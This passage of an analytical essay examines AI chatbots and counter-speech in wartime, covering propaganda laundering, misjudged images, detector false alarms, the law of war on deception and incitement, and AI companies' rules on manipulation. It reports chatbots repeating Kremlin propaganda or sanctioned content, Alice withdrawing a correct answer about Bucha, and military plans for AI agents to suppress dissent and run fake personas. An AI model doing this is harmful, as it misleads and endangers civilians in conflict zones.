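Reprints like this are partly deliberate. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) describes how material from outlets under EU sanctions keeps circulating through a network of other websites. Mukhina's *How one invented claim becomes a chatbot’s confident answer in cognitive warfare* (2026) reports a warning from the head of Ukraine's drone forces that Russia is flooding chatbots with millions of fake articles. His figure should be treated with some caution because he is fighting Russia, but Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) shows that in July 2026 researchers were still finding chatbots that cited Russian propaganda.

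A model's accuracy can also depend on the language of the question. Samokhodskyi, in *Auditing AI in the Age of Conflict and Propaganda*, asked chatbots about Russian disinformation in English, Ukrainian and Russian. Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *Russia's war in Ukraine*, reports that the Western models were mostly accurate. DeepSeek was mostly accurate in English and Ukrainian, but in Russian it endorsed Kremlin propaganda in 29% of cases and gave misleading facts in 14%. There were only seven questions, so these percentages may represent just two answers and one answer, respectively. Still, a charity that uses such a model to serve two communities in their own languages could give them different accounts of the same massacre, and neither community would see the other's version.

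The Russian chatbot Alice made a different kind of error. When asked in English whether the Bucha massacre was staged, it gave a correct answer, then replaced it with a message that it couldn't respond.

Western models were sometimes too even-handed. Grok's response described the question of who had provoked the war as "highly contentious". Such caution is right when the facts are unsettled, but it misleads readers about events that investigators have documented thoroughly. A model therefore needs current information about which facts are settled, which can change within days during a war.

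### The graves at Minab

On 28 February 2026, American strikes hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian authorities reported about 170 deaths, including at least 110 schoolchildren. Days later, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves. Some opposition accounts run by Iranians abroad immediately called it AI-generated (Alimardani and Rigot, *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, 2026). Later checks confirmed it was real.

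An AI instructed to correct fake images of the war would have had reason to distrust the photograph of the children's graves, because the government that posted it had a long record of lying and fakes were widespread. If the AI had replied "This image is AI-generated", it would have been making a reasonable guess about a typical wartime image, but it would also have wrongly told grieving parents that their children's graves didn't exist.

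Corrections are especially likely to be wrong in the first hours because the evidence that would settle the question isn't available yet. The writer has to rely on what is usually true, and readers can't tell that from a confident sentence. EBU Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines* found that five days into the war, people were sharing false material as real and flagging real images as false.

The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage that fakes give to people who want to dismiss real evidence. Just Security's *When AI Fuels Atrocities* explains that the mere existence of deepfakes gives them this advantage. An actual fake helps them even more. In April 2024, somebody used AI to add a third leg to an injured man in a photograph from Gaza's Al Shifa Hospital. The altered version circulated as proof that pictures of Palestinian victims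 were fake.

Fakes can do damage even when they support a true claim. In January 2026 the Iranian government violently suppressed protests, and in April a pro-Israel commentator posted an AI-generated picture of blood-soaked streets in Tehran as if it showed the killings. Fact-checkers exposed it, and Alimardani and Rigot argue that the episode helped the regime cast doubt on genuine records of the massacres. Someone correcting such a picture should therefore say both that it is fake and that the killings happened. Counter-speech should not use invented photographs, even to illustrate a true message.

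Living people can also be mistaken for AI creations. Saeed Ismail, a 22-year-old in Gaza, was raising money online to feed his family. *The Rise of AI Is Making Life Even Harder for Real People* (Novak, 2025) describes how social media users decided he was AI-generated because his blanket had the words "pealistic" and "spfcation" woven into it. Garbled English like this is common on cheap textiles, as anyone who shopped in those markets would know.

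Detecting AI images wouldn't solve the whole problem, because real footage can also mislead. In May 2025 a video showed Palestinians cheering for food at a US- and Israeli-backed aid site. Many viewers called it AI-generated, but the forensics expert Hany Farid found no sign that it was. Alimardani and Rigot say the footage was real but was misleadingly presented as evidence that Palestinians welcomed the organisation running the site. A reply that only confirmed the video was authentic would have been accurate, but it would have helped the propaganda.

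Wrongly casting doubt on a message is most dangerous when the message is a warning. If an AI calls a real evacuation notice fake, people who would otherwise have left could stay and be killed. During the attacks on Iran in June 2025, many Iranians distrusted Israel's evacuation notices, while AI-generated alerts and fake official messages circulated alongside the real ones. The cases that Alimardani and Rigot collect don't show how many people ignored a genuine warning as a result.

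### Who gets the rebuke?

In the main experiment with AI replies on X, the researchers checked every hateful post by hand before answering it. A service that handles thousands of posts a day would probably use software to choose which ones to answer. Suppose it scans 100,000 posts, of which 1%, or 1,000, are dangerous speech. If its detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it will flag 900 dangerous posts and 4,950 others.

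That sounds like a good detector. It flags 900 dangerous posts and 4,950 harmless ones, 5,850 in all, so only about 15% of the people it flags have posted dangerous speech. In general,

$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{b \times r}{b \times r + (1-b) \times f}$$

where *b* is the share of posts that are dangerous, *r* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* the share of harmless posts it wrongly flags. Because harmless posts are so common, *f* matters enormously. To be right even half the time, this detector would have to bring its false alarms down from 5% to about 0.9%.

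Chala's audit shows how a high figure can hide this problem. When the best classifier flagged an Amharic post as hateful, it was right 91% of the time, but about 70% of the Amharic posts in the test were hateful. It wrongly flagged 20 of the 139 that weren't. If only 1% of posts were hateful and the error rates stayed the same, its flags would be right about 4% of the time. The true figure would probably be higher, because the test contained a lot of counter-speech, which is harder to classify than posts about football.

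So the service rebukes 4,950 people who did nothing wrong. Many would ignore it and mute the account. But the audit suggests that the 4,950 would include a disproportionate number of people who were arguing against hatred, whose voices the service most needs. Meron, a volunteer fact-checker during the Tigray war, told Chala that she sometimes avoids a phrase she needs to discuss because the system may penalize the post. A rebuke from a counter-speech bot would give people like her another reason to keep quiet.

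A public rebuke also accuses a named person of stirring up violence in front of everyone who sees it. The Star's *Online threats in Ethiopia reveal content moderation failures* (2025) describes the case of Meareg Amare, a university lecturer in northern Ethiopia. Facebook posts gave his name, photograph and address and accused him of belonging to the Tigrayan rebel movement, which his family denies. He was murdered in 2021. A bot's lecture about tolerance is much milder than those posts, but it could still make someone a target for people looking for enemies. If even one in a thousand of the wrongly rebuked people were attacked because of it, there would be about five victims for every 100,000 posts scanned.

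### One mistake in thousands of messages

People who write counter-speech by hand also make mistakes, but they usually don't all make the same one. If a hundred volunteers each translate the name of an armed group, a few may confuse it with the name of an ethnic group, and the others can correct them. A model that makes this error may repeat it in every message the service sends that day, and readers may take the repetition as confirmation.

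Models can also be inconsistent, which makes them hard to test. Makhortykh, Sydorova and colleagues (2024) found that answers from three earlier chatbots about the war in Ukraine varied substantially, so users encountered false claims more or less at random. A deployer who tests a prompt once and gets a good answer can't assume that other users will get one too.

Denying a rumour to people who haven't heard it can spread it. When messages cost almost nothing to send, it is also tempting to send them to everyone and drop Una Hakika's rule of sending findings on incendiary rumours only to the places that reported them. Suppose 2,000 of a district's 50,000 people have heard that the herders have guns. If a charity sends everyone a denial, and 5% of the 48,000 who hadn't heard the rumour remember only the part about guns, the denial adds 2,400 people to the rumour's audience, more than doubling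 it.

Mass replies can also expose the people who respond. If a villager thanks the bot or argues with it in public, his neighbours can see that he is talking to a foreign charity, or to whoever they think runs the bot. Private chats aren't necessarily safer. During the crackdown in Iran in January 2026, guards at checkpoints searched phones and detained anyone with footage of the protests. A saved conversation about leaving a militia could be just as dangerous to carry.

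### Would local reviewers catch the errors?

The most obvious safeguard is to have people who speak the language and know the place check each message before it goes out. In the invented example, reviewing 5,850 flagged posts at one minute each would take about 98 hours, or a day's work for twelve people. If the reviewers wrongly approved 5% of the false alarms and wrongly rejected 10% of the correct flags, the service would send about 1,060 replies, three quarters of them to people who had posted dangerous speech. About 250 people would still be wrongly rebuked, down from 4,950 without review.

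Most of the evidence comes from practitioners. Chala interviewed 20 Ethiopian fact-checkers and counter-speakers, who use AI to sort posts, translate and write drafts but make the final decision themselves. "I do not trust them with final meaning," said Ermias, who runs a Facebook page against misinformation. They also rewrite the drafts heavily, because readers in their communities would distrust the generic tone. Chala didn't measure how many errors this review catches, and the interviewees have some reason to value their own work. Still, a local speaker would often quickly spot the mistakes found in the audit, such as confusing a quotation with an endorsement.

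Local reviewers aren't neutral, though. Chala's participants described rival groups that attack each other politically by reporting each other's posts. A service in a divided district therefore needs reviewers from both communities, and it should normally not respond to a post when they disagree about what it means. It also needs to let people appeal a rebuke to someone other than the original detector.

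Reviewing is also hard on the people who do it. Senait, who organises a fact-checking campaign, said the work takes "time, sleep, attention, and sometimes peace of mind". Most of the people Chala interviewed are volunteers, without the counselling or protection that an employer might provide. A deployer that depends on local reviewers should pay them and, where necessary, keep their names off the messages. If it can't find Afan Oromo speakers it trusts, it shouldn't run the service in that language.

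### Better sources, slower verdicts and smaller aims

Developers can also restrict a model to sources that people have vetted. The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) describes tests that Reporters Without Borders ran in June and August 2026. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok reproduced material from sanctioned Russian outlets when testers asked for it, while Meta AI refused. So filtering known outlets is possible, though the tests don't show whether Meta AI would detect the same claims on an unfamiliar website.

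Vetted sources make mistakes too. The German broadcaster DW reports that AI-manipulated pictures of Iran reached *Der Spiegel* and the broadcaster RTL through reputable photo agencies. Those agencies had all got the pictures from one French agency, which got them from an Iranian one, so several respected suppliers amounted to a single source. Vetted sources may also have nothing on what happened at a river crossing tonight, and then the model should say that it doesn't know.

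Waiting allows time for that evidence to arrive. A reply about the Minab photograph would have been much safer after the checks than before them. But one case does not show whether delay helps in general, and waiting is little use to someone who needs to know whether to leave the house. A service can usually postpone its verdict, but it can say straight away that nobody has confirmed the report and when it will write again.

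Finally, deployers could limit a service to practical information, such as which clinic is open, which roads are passable or how to check whether an alert is genuine, instead of having it argue about who committed a massacre. The evidence that this reduces harm is indirect. The radio broadcasts to the LRA mixed practical details with family appeals, so their results don't show how much the details contributed. People in Iran clearly needed practical information, because evacuation notices were vague or arrived at night during a communications blackout.

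Practical information avoids most disputes about blame, but people act on it immediately, so errors can be deadly. Each message needs a source and a time, as in "The bridge was open at 16:00, according to the clinic beside it," because there may be soldiers on the bridge by 18:00. A service that can't keep checking whether the bridge is open should give people the clinic's phone number instead.

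## Who has the right to speak to a population at war, and what does the law forbid?

In a war, a message such as a clinic's phone number may come from an army, a foreign government or a charity that nobody in the district invited. International law forbids these senders a few kinds of message, most of them connected with killing. It contains much less about lying to civilians and very little about who should be speaking to them.

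### Ruses, treachery and threats

Propaganda is generally lawful in war, and so is much lying. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that updates the Geneva Conventions for wars between states, permits ruses. These are acts meant to mislead an adversary or make him act recklessly, and the article lists misinformation as an example.

The same article bans killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy. Perfidy means getting him to rely on a protection under the law of war, while intending to betray him. If a chatbot tells a fighter that he can surrender safely at a river crossing, and soldiers are waiting there to shoot him, the message is part of a war crime. A false offer of amnesty is harder to classify, because an amnesty normally comes from a country's own law, not the law of war.

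Article 51(2) of Additional Protocol I prohibits threats of violence whose primary purpose is to spread terror among civilians, and Additional Protocol II has the same rule for civil wars. Some frightening messages are still legal, and Article 57 of Protocol I requires armies to warn civilians of attacks that may affect them, unless circumstances do not permit it. The Fourth Geneva Convention forbids an occupying army to use even truthful propaganda to get the people it rules to enlist.

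States must not encourage others to commit war crimes either. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States had done this by giving Nicaragua's Contra rebels a manual on psychological operations.

| Message from an army | Who receives it | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| "Ten thousand of us are at the ford." (False) | Enemy fighters | Lawful ruse |
| "Surrender at the ford and we'll treat you as prisoners." (An ambush is waiting) | Enemy fighters | Perfidy, if the ambush kills or injures them |
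| "We'll burn your villages one by one." | Families | Unlawful, if meant chiefly to terrorise them |
| "Kill the herders before they kill you." | A friendly militia | Unlawful encouragement of war crimes, and possibly incitement to genocide |
| "The road north is safe." (False) | Families | Unsettled, unless the army means to harm them |

### Where propaganda becomes incitement

Article III of the Genocide Convention makes direct and public incitement to genocide a crime, whether or not anyone acts on it. Article 20 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights covers more speech, obliging states to ban war propaganda and any advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. The United States ratified the covenant with a reservation protecting its own free-speech rules. Article 20 places this duty on governments, so it doesn't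 authorise a foreign army or charity to police anybody's speech.

The tribunal for Rwanda had to distinguish hateful propaganda from incitement to genocide. In December 2003 it convicted two founders of RTLM, the radio station that had called for the killing of Tutsi, and the editor of the extremist newspaper *Kangura*. In November 2007 the appeal judges overturned many of the convictions and shortened all three sentences. They held that hate speech alone is not direct incitement to genocide, but that coded language can be if the audience understands it. They accepted that RTLM had incited genocide after 6 April 1994, the day the president's plane was shot down, but found this unproven for its broadcasts earlier that year.

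A court with years to study the evidence found the crime proven only from the point when the massacres had begun. That threshold is too late for deciding when to reply to a broadcast, and counter-speech can start sooner because it doesn't require a conviction.

### Is it legal to lie to civilians?

The rule on ruses refers to misleading an adversary, and a family looking for a safe road is not an adversary. But no article plainly forbids lying to that family. If an army lures civilians onto a road in order to shell them, the shelling is illegal with or without the lie. If it falsely announces that the hospital has closed because it wants the road clear for its trucks, a woman in labour may stay at home and die. The ban on attacking civilians would not cover her death, because nobody attacked her.

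Additional Protocol I requires "constant care" to spare civilians in military operations, but lawyers disagree about whether an information campaign counts as a military operation. The *Tallinn Manual*, an influential guide to the law of cyber operations, does not count purely psychological operations as attacks, so the rules on attacks don't cover them. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the law of war limits information operations, for example where they encourage violations or obstruct medical and relief workers.

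Eian Katz argued in the Red Cross's law journal in 2021 that treating wartime disinformation as a permissible ruse no longer makes sense given the harm it can do. It can expose civilians to revenge attacks, distort information they need to survive and cause severe mental suffering. Katz found that several bodies of law offer some protection but leave many gaps. Until states close those gaps, a deployer that cares about civilians should treat any false statement about roads, hospitals, food or surrender as forbidden. This would restrict the deployer very little, since it can keep a troop movement secret without lying about which roads are safe.

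### Does Europe's AI law apply?

The European Union's AI Act is the closest thing to a law written for persuasive chatbots. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It also bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. These bans have applied since 2 February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

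Under the harm condition, deceptive counter-speech may not be a prohibited practice if nobody gets hurt. For example, a message in which an invented mother begs young men to stay at home may be allowed if they stay and come to no harm, but it may well be prohibited if they stay without guards and raiders kill them.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required that people be told when they are dealing directly with an AI, unless it is obvious. Deployers must label deepfakes and AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest. Such text needs no label if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it, so a charity worker who checks and signs a bulletin need not label it. Developers must also build machine-readable marks into AI-generated content, although systems already on the market got extra time to comply.

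Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private contractor runs them. The Act applies mainly to organisations based in the EU, companies that sell AI there and systems whose output people use there. It would probably cover a German charity texting villagers in the Tana Delta, but it would not cover an army holding ten thousand conversations under false names, even though the army has more reason to deceive people.

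### The fight over jamming RTLM

The law also restricts anyone who wants to silence a station, even one that calls for murder. RTLM had great power over individual lives. Jamie Metzl, a former UN human rights officer, recounts in *Rwandan Genocide and the International Law of Radio Jamming* (1997) that one journalist named on air repeatedly phoned the station to beg it to retract his "death warrant". The station did so, and he survived.

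On 3 May 1994 the US Committee for Refugees, a charity, publicly asked Washington to jam the broadcasts. Two days later Frank Wisner, the Pentagon's head of policy, advised the White House against it. Ferroggiaro (2001), who edited the declassified record for the National Security Archive, summarises Wisner as arguing that jamming would be "ineffective and expensive" and that helping the relief effort would be wiser. The Independent's *America 'in touch with genocide suspect' as UN force left Rwanda* adds that he cited the mountains and the safety of the slow jamming aircraft.

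On 1 June, in his *Letter to The Honorable Warren Christopher, Secretary of State* (1994), Senator Edward Kennedy again asked for the United States to act with its UN allies. Papers collected as the Department of Defense's *DoD Support for Humanitarian Efforts in Rwanda* (1994) record Pentagon officials' objections that the jamming aircraft cost about $8,500 an hour, needed a fairly secure area to fly in and would have to operate around the clock until the massacres ended.

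At that price, jamming for all hundred days of the genocide would have cost about $20 million. That was a large sum but not an unthinkable one, since in July the State Department was passing $19 million to the UN for relief.

Government lawyers also objected that jamming by the United States alone would violate international agreements on transmissions. Jamming through the UN would probably have required a mandate under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets the Security Council authorise force and other coercive measures. Officials added that either route would call into question the neutrality of whoever did the jamming.

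The legal objection was shaped by a dispute with the Soviet Union, which began jamming American and British broadcasts in 1948 and had about a thousand jamming stations by 1949. The United States had defended the free flow of radio across borders ever since, partly to protect stations such as Radio Free Europe. Metzl asked whether the rule still made sense when the station to be jammed was organising a genocide.

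The legal objection made very little sense in this case. Article I of the Genocide Convention obliges states to prevent genocide, and it would be strange if rules on radio interference outranked it. A mandate was also obtainable. On 22 June, less than two weeks after the Pentagon listed the lack of one as an obstacle, the Security Council gave France a Chapter VII mandate to send troops. Washington had also pressed for the withdrawal of UN peacekeepers in April, which suggests that officials were reluctant to act and welcomed the lawyers' reason not to.

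Washington could have answered RTLM without any mandate. On 26 April, American officials discussed a radio campaign and ways to show Rwandan listeners how the outside world saw the killing. But Voice of America had no service in Kinyarwanda, the language nearly all Rwandans speak, until 1996, and the UN mission had no station during the genocide. A language model could now draft a Kinyarwanda bulletin in seconds, which would have removed the language obstacle.

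A year later, when Hutu extremists were broadcasting against Tutsi from near Burundi's border with Zaire, the Pentagon considered helping Burundi's government buy jamming equipment and learn to use it. The government's consent would have made this much easier to defend in law. But the plan would have given control of the airwaves to a government whose Tutsi-led army was, in the American ambassador's judgment in September 1995, the principal cause of deaths in the country.

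### Information intervention

Metzl wanted the UN to be better prepared next time, so he proposed a special unit for what he called information intervention. According to Zehle (2004), it would monitor local media in conflict regions, offer "peace broadcasts" and intervene if necessary, which for Metzl could include jamming. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Hate-Radio Jamming Would Send Wrong Signal* dismissed this "jam squad" as a lousy idea born of noble intentions. One worry is that governments that like to silence foreign stations would cite the UN's example. The UN never created the unit.

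*Forging Peace* describes how outside powers have intervened in the media of countries in conflict, with methods ranging from bombing and seizing transmitters to introducing new media laws. In 1997 NATO troops took over Bosnian Serb television transmitters, relying on the authority that the Dayton peace agreement gave international officials. In 1999 NATO bombed Serbia's state broadcaster in Belgrade and killed 16 people. A committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal later wrote that media that incite crimes, "as in Rwanda", are a legitimate target, but media that only spread propaganda to support a war are not.

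The Security Council used a gentler method in Côte d'Ivoire in 2004. It demanded that the authorities stop broadcasts inciting hatred and violence, told the UN mission to monitor such broadcasts, and threatened sanctions against people who publicly incited violence. In 2006 it imposed sanctions on the youth leader Charles Blé Goudé.

Giovanni De Gregorio and Nicole Stremlau suggest in *Information Interventions and Social Media* (2021) that this doctrine could inspire legal rules for online hate and disinformation. They draw on the Responsibility to Protect, governments' 2005 commitment to protect people from genocide and similar crimes, including by preventing incitement. But a government can't block a single Facebook post the way it can jam a broadcast frequency. It has to persuade the platform to remove the post, or cut off a whole service that people may also need to find their families.

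AI makes it harder to distinguish answering a speaker from silencing him. People can still find his message after one reply, but ten thousand automated replies an hour may bury it as thoroughly as jamming blocks a radio broadcast. Anyone planning replies on that scale should have to justify them as they would justify jamming.

### Armies and automated influence

*Pentagon Document* (Biddle, 2025) describes a wish list of technology that US Special Operations Command hoped to buy within five to seven years. The command wanted systems of AI agents to "increase the scale of influence operations" abroad, partly to "suppress dissenting arguments". Its stated reason was that the information environment moves too fast for military personnel to engage an online audience adequately.

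A spokesman told Biddle that human oversight and decision-making are required for all the command's AI. But if people are too slow to write the messages, they will probably be too slow to check them. Oversight would then mean approving a campaign in advance, with nobody reading the messages sent to any particular person. The spokesman also said that such operations do not target the American public. US law and policy generally protect Americans from their own military's propaganda, but people abroad have no equivalent protection.

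Filipinos had already been the target of a covert campaign. Reuters reported in 2024 that the US military had used fake accounts posing as Filipinos to disparage China's Sinovac vaccine from 2020 into 2021. It found at least 300 such accounts on X. Several senior American diplomats had objected to the campaign. The Philippines was an American ally, and for much of that time Sinovac's was the main vaccine available there.

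The campaign's planners could have called this counter-speech, because they were partly responding to false Chinese claims that the United States had brought the virus to Wuhan. But they did so by frightening a third country's population about a vaccine. Nobody has measured how many people refused the vaccine because of it. The law of war did not apply because the two countries were not at war. International law does forbid states to intervene coercively in each other's affairs, though lawyers disagree about when deception amounts to coercion. Czepulonis (2025), in *Disinformation Online and the Principle of Non-Intervention*, warns that modern disinformation can seriously weaken social order and even national security.

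### Blue helmets on the radio

UN missions have clearer permission to speak. For example, the Security Council has told its mission in South Sudan, which runs Radio Miraya, to monitor and report hate speech and incitement. In 2002 the mission in Congo and the Swiss foundation Hirondelle launched Radio Okapi, whose Congolese journalists broadcast in French and local languages.

According to the political scientist Dan Lindley, an earlier UN mission, which oversaw Namibia's independence election, used such communication to reassure voters of its impartiality, calm refugees and dispel false rumours of violence. The mission had people on the ground, so it could report when an area was quiet.

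A mandate doesn't guarantee trust. In July 2022 crowds in eastern Congo attacked UN bases because they believed the mission had failed to protect them, and dozens of people died. Residents who distrust the mission would also distrust a persuasive AI system bearing the UN's logo. The system might deepen their distrust if the mission used private conversations to gather intelligence, or if residents merely thought it did.

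### What peacebuilders advise

Peacebuilding organisations mostly recommend that AI assist people rather than speak in their place. Dialogue Action's *New Directions in Mediation & Conflict Resolution* (2025), based on round tables at Oxford, London and Stanford institutions, stresses that negotiation depends on relationships and warns that careless use of technology could derail it. The round-table experts recommend that mediators define the problems and help design and test the tools.

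The strictest advice comes from the OSCE's *Ethical Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a policy brief on preventing violent extremism. The OSCE is a European security organisation, and the brief is not an agreed position of its member states. The brief cautions organisations against using generative AI for this work until they have reduced the risks to an acceptable level. It advises them to consult the people affected, run small pilots and tell users when they are dealing with an AI.

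The OSCE brief also mentions projects that use chatbots to "de-radicalise" people and assess how dangerous they are. A chatbot that does both counsels people and informs on them. In a country with a loose definition of extremism, a biased assessment could put someone in prison.

A more optimistic review comes from the International Panel on the Information Environment, a group of scientists who examined more than 600 documents about AI and peacebuilding. Slachmuijlder's *AI: Hope or Hazard for Peace?* (2025) reports that the panel found poor infrastructure, short-lived donor projects and tools designed mainly in English were holding AI back more than any lack of evidence.

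The disagreement with the OSCE is smaller than it looks, because the two groups have different uses of AI in mind. The evidence Slachmuijlder describes is mostly about consultation, in which AI helps many people to be heard. *Leveraging AI in peace processes* (Wählisch and Kufus, 2025) describes how the UN used AI in 2020 to gather the views of hundreds of Yemenis on a ceasefire. Similar dialogues in Libya produced a call for an end to foreign intervention. The OSCE is mainly worried about systems that try to change people, and there is much less evidence from conflict zones about those.

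Bethencourt and colleagues want developers to hire conflict specialists and to start with simple measures, such as asking people whether they really want to post something harmful. When Twitter tried this, 34% of those asked revised their reply or didn't post it. This approach lets the person writing decide first, without a foreign party trying to persuade them.

### What could give someone the right to speak?

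These deployers claim legitimacy on different grounds. The most formal is a legal mandate, which shows that somebody authorised the message and can withdraw permission, but a mandate is only as legitimate as the body that grants it. Ferroggiaro notes that Rwanda held a seat on the Security Council in 1994, so a representative of the government committing the genocide took part in the meetings about it.

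Consent from the people concerned is a better ground for speaking to them, and messages they write themselves are better still. Mersal, a service that consults Sudanese people mainly through automated WhatsApp conversations, has a diverse Sudanese steering committee. In a divided district, one community's consent isn't enough. If farmers approve a service that tells everybody where the herders are camped, the herders need a veto. Local authorship is also easy to fake. Just Security reports that AI-generated avatars in Burkina Faso posed as "pan-Africanists" in support of the military government.

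Impartiality matters because listeners need to know that the sender would report an attack by either side. It does not require treating both sides as equally guilty. For example, a station that described the Rwandan genocide as mutual violence would have been wrong, even if it sounded balanced.

Of the grounds for a right to speak, openness about the source is the one senders have the least excuse to ignore, because even a charity without a mandate or an army that is not impartial can say who it is. Readers can then judge the sender's motives and know whom to blame.

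People who have none of these usually appeal to the protection of life. That can be enough to justify a narrow act, such as a stranger warning people that a bridge is mined without first asking permission. It is a much weaker justification for a six-month campaign to change what a population thinks, because the emergency that excused the stranger from asking will have passed. A campaign needs more consent the longer it lasts and the more it tries to persuade.

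### Can a warring party offer counter-speech at all?

Arguably, anything a warring party tells the population is a weapon, so an army's "counter-speech" is just propaganda. The Philippine campaign makes this view plausible. An army wants to win, so it will be tempted to correct only the rumours that hurt it.

Some of the most valuable counter-speech can come only from a party to the war. A militia commander who tells his own men that the herders' children are not enemies has more influence over them than a charity would. Additional Protocol I requires commanders to prevent violations by their forces, so he is also doing his legal duty. Only the army can credibly promise not to shoot fighters who surrender, because only it can keep that promise.

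The Rwandan Patriotic Front, the mostly Tutsi rebel army that ended the genocide, had a station called Radio Muhabura. Its broadcasts were both propaganda and counter-speech. They glorified the rebels and played down the differences between Hutu and Tutsi while RTLM was calling for extermination. But rebel soldiers killed thousands of civilians, so Hutu listeners had good reason to doubt that they would be safe with the rebels.

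The claim is therefore too strong, but it points to a useful limit. A warring party is most believable when it speaks openly about what it controls, such as its own orders, prisoners and guns, and gives something up by doing so. It is least believable about the enemy's crimes and intentions. An army could reasonably use AI to translate "We have ordered our men not to enter the camp" into every local language, if it has given that order. It has no comparable right to run the forty "local mothers", even when the army and the mothers would want the same thing.

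## What should a model do when it is asked for counter-speech?

The law leaves armies fairly free to lie to civilians, but AI companies have their own rules for what their models write. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, each publish a document on how their models should behave. Neither company wrote its document with wartime counter-speech in mind, so a model has to rely on their rules about manipulation, extremism, honesty and acting without instructions.

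### OpenAI's Model Spec

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the new text with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found them similar in philosophy and in practice.

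The most relevant rules are already in the October 2025 text, in which OpenAI (2025) promises not to let anyone use its models for targeted or scaled manipulation, or to undermine human autonomy. A narrower rule forbids models from producing content designed to manipulate the political views of a particular person or demographic group. This is a "root" rule, so neither users nor businesses that build on the model can switch it off. Under it, a model may write a candidate's speech that addresses everyone, but not a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities or posts that use young Britons' money worries to turn them against their government.

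The rule covers tailoring even when the person asks for it. In one example, a 41-year-old father of two wants the model to change his mind about a candidate. The model should give him general arguments for the other side and neutral information on the subjects he cares about, but not persuasion tailored to him. OpenAI explains that otherwise anyone could get around the rule by pretending to be the person they want to manipulate.

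The rule on tailoring is a sensible precaution, but it probably targets the less persuasive technique. In the large British study of political persuasion, packing in factual claims worked much better than tailoring. A model could obey the rule and still overwhelm a frightened villager with claims he can't check.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have changed the rule since. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) list no change to it in the revisions up to August 2026, and neither does the October note reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). Such notes can leave out small edits.

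OpenAI made a bigger change to its separate framework for catastrophic risks in April 2025. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company had stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. That left OpenAI to address them mainly through its usage rules and monitoring after release.

OpenAI's Model Spec treats counter-speech as something a model can offer. For example, a model should refuse to write a pamphlet to convince young people to join ISIS, but it can explain how such pamphlets work and suggest counter-messaging that teachers, families and communities could use. If a user seems drawn to extremism, OpenAI wants the model to discourage them itself, without moralising or lecturing. This is an exception, since models should otherwise avoid steering people's opinions.

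Whether to write for ISIS is an easy question, though. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples are also easy, in that several rules would give the same answer, so they teach little about hard cases.

### Claude's constitution

Anthropic published its constitution for Claude in January 2026, and any other training or instruction it gives Claude should be consistent with that document. The company generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, but it accepts that rules make most sense when errors would be very serious, when individual judgement may be unreliable, or when the lack of a firm commitment would give people an incentive to manipulate the model. All three conditions hold in a war, so by Anthropic's own reasoning, wartime persuasion needs at least a few firm rules.

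When Claude speaks for itself, it may influence people through evidence, demonstrations and sound arguments. It may appeal to emotion or self-interest only where the appeal is accurate and relevant, and it must not exploit psychological weaknesses. Anthropic adds that if Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. This test is close to the account of manipulation as hidden influence. Anthropic also worries that, because Claude talks with so many people, nudging them all towards its own views could affect a society far more than one person doing the same.

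When someone asks Claude for a speech or essay arguing one side of a question, the text isn't Claude's own sincere assertion, so writing it isn't lying, even if Claude would argue the opposite. Whether Claude should write it depends on the potential harm: how likely and severe it is, whether it is reversible, how many people it would affect, whether they consented, and how much Claude would add to what the person could do anyway.

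So the honesty rules alone don't stop Claude from writing "I'm a mother from your village", just as they don't stop it from writing a play. If Claude refuses, the reason has to be the probable harm. Different rules apply if a charity puts Claude in a chat window and the young man talks to it directly. Claude may then use another name, but it must not deny being an AI when he sincerely wants to know, or manipulate him against his interests. A sentence that is acceptable in a draft for a scriptwriter can therefore be unacceptable in a private conversation.

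In *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues object that Anthropic leaves its ethical terms undefined, and recommend basing them on human rights law. That would help with incitement, which the law defines fairly well, but less with manipulation, where the law has the same gaps as the constitution.

### Usage policies and how companies enforce them

Customers must follow a provider's usage policy even when the model would produce text that the policy prohibits. OpenAI's policy bans manipulation, deception, impersonation and political campaigning, and its October 2025 version also requires OpenAI's approval for national security and intelligence uses. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to such policies, found the bans on manipulation and deception unchanged in late July 2026.

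Anthropic's policy forbids fake personas that mislead people about where content comes from. In 2024 the company announced exceptions for selected government agencies, but kept its ban on disinformation campaigns. Google's generative AI policy bans passing off a model's work as purely human to deceive people, though Google may make exceptions when the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. A deployer who thinks messages from an invented mother will stop a massacre would need to ask for this exception, and Google would decide whether to grant it.

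Companies usually enforce these bans after a model has written something. In May 2024 OpenAI said it had disrupted five covert influence operations in three months. They included Doppelgänger, the Russian campaign that copied news sites, and one run by Stoic, an Israeli company whose fake accounts commented on the war in Gaza. OpenAI found little sign that any of them had gained a larger audience by using its models.

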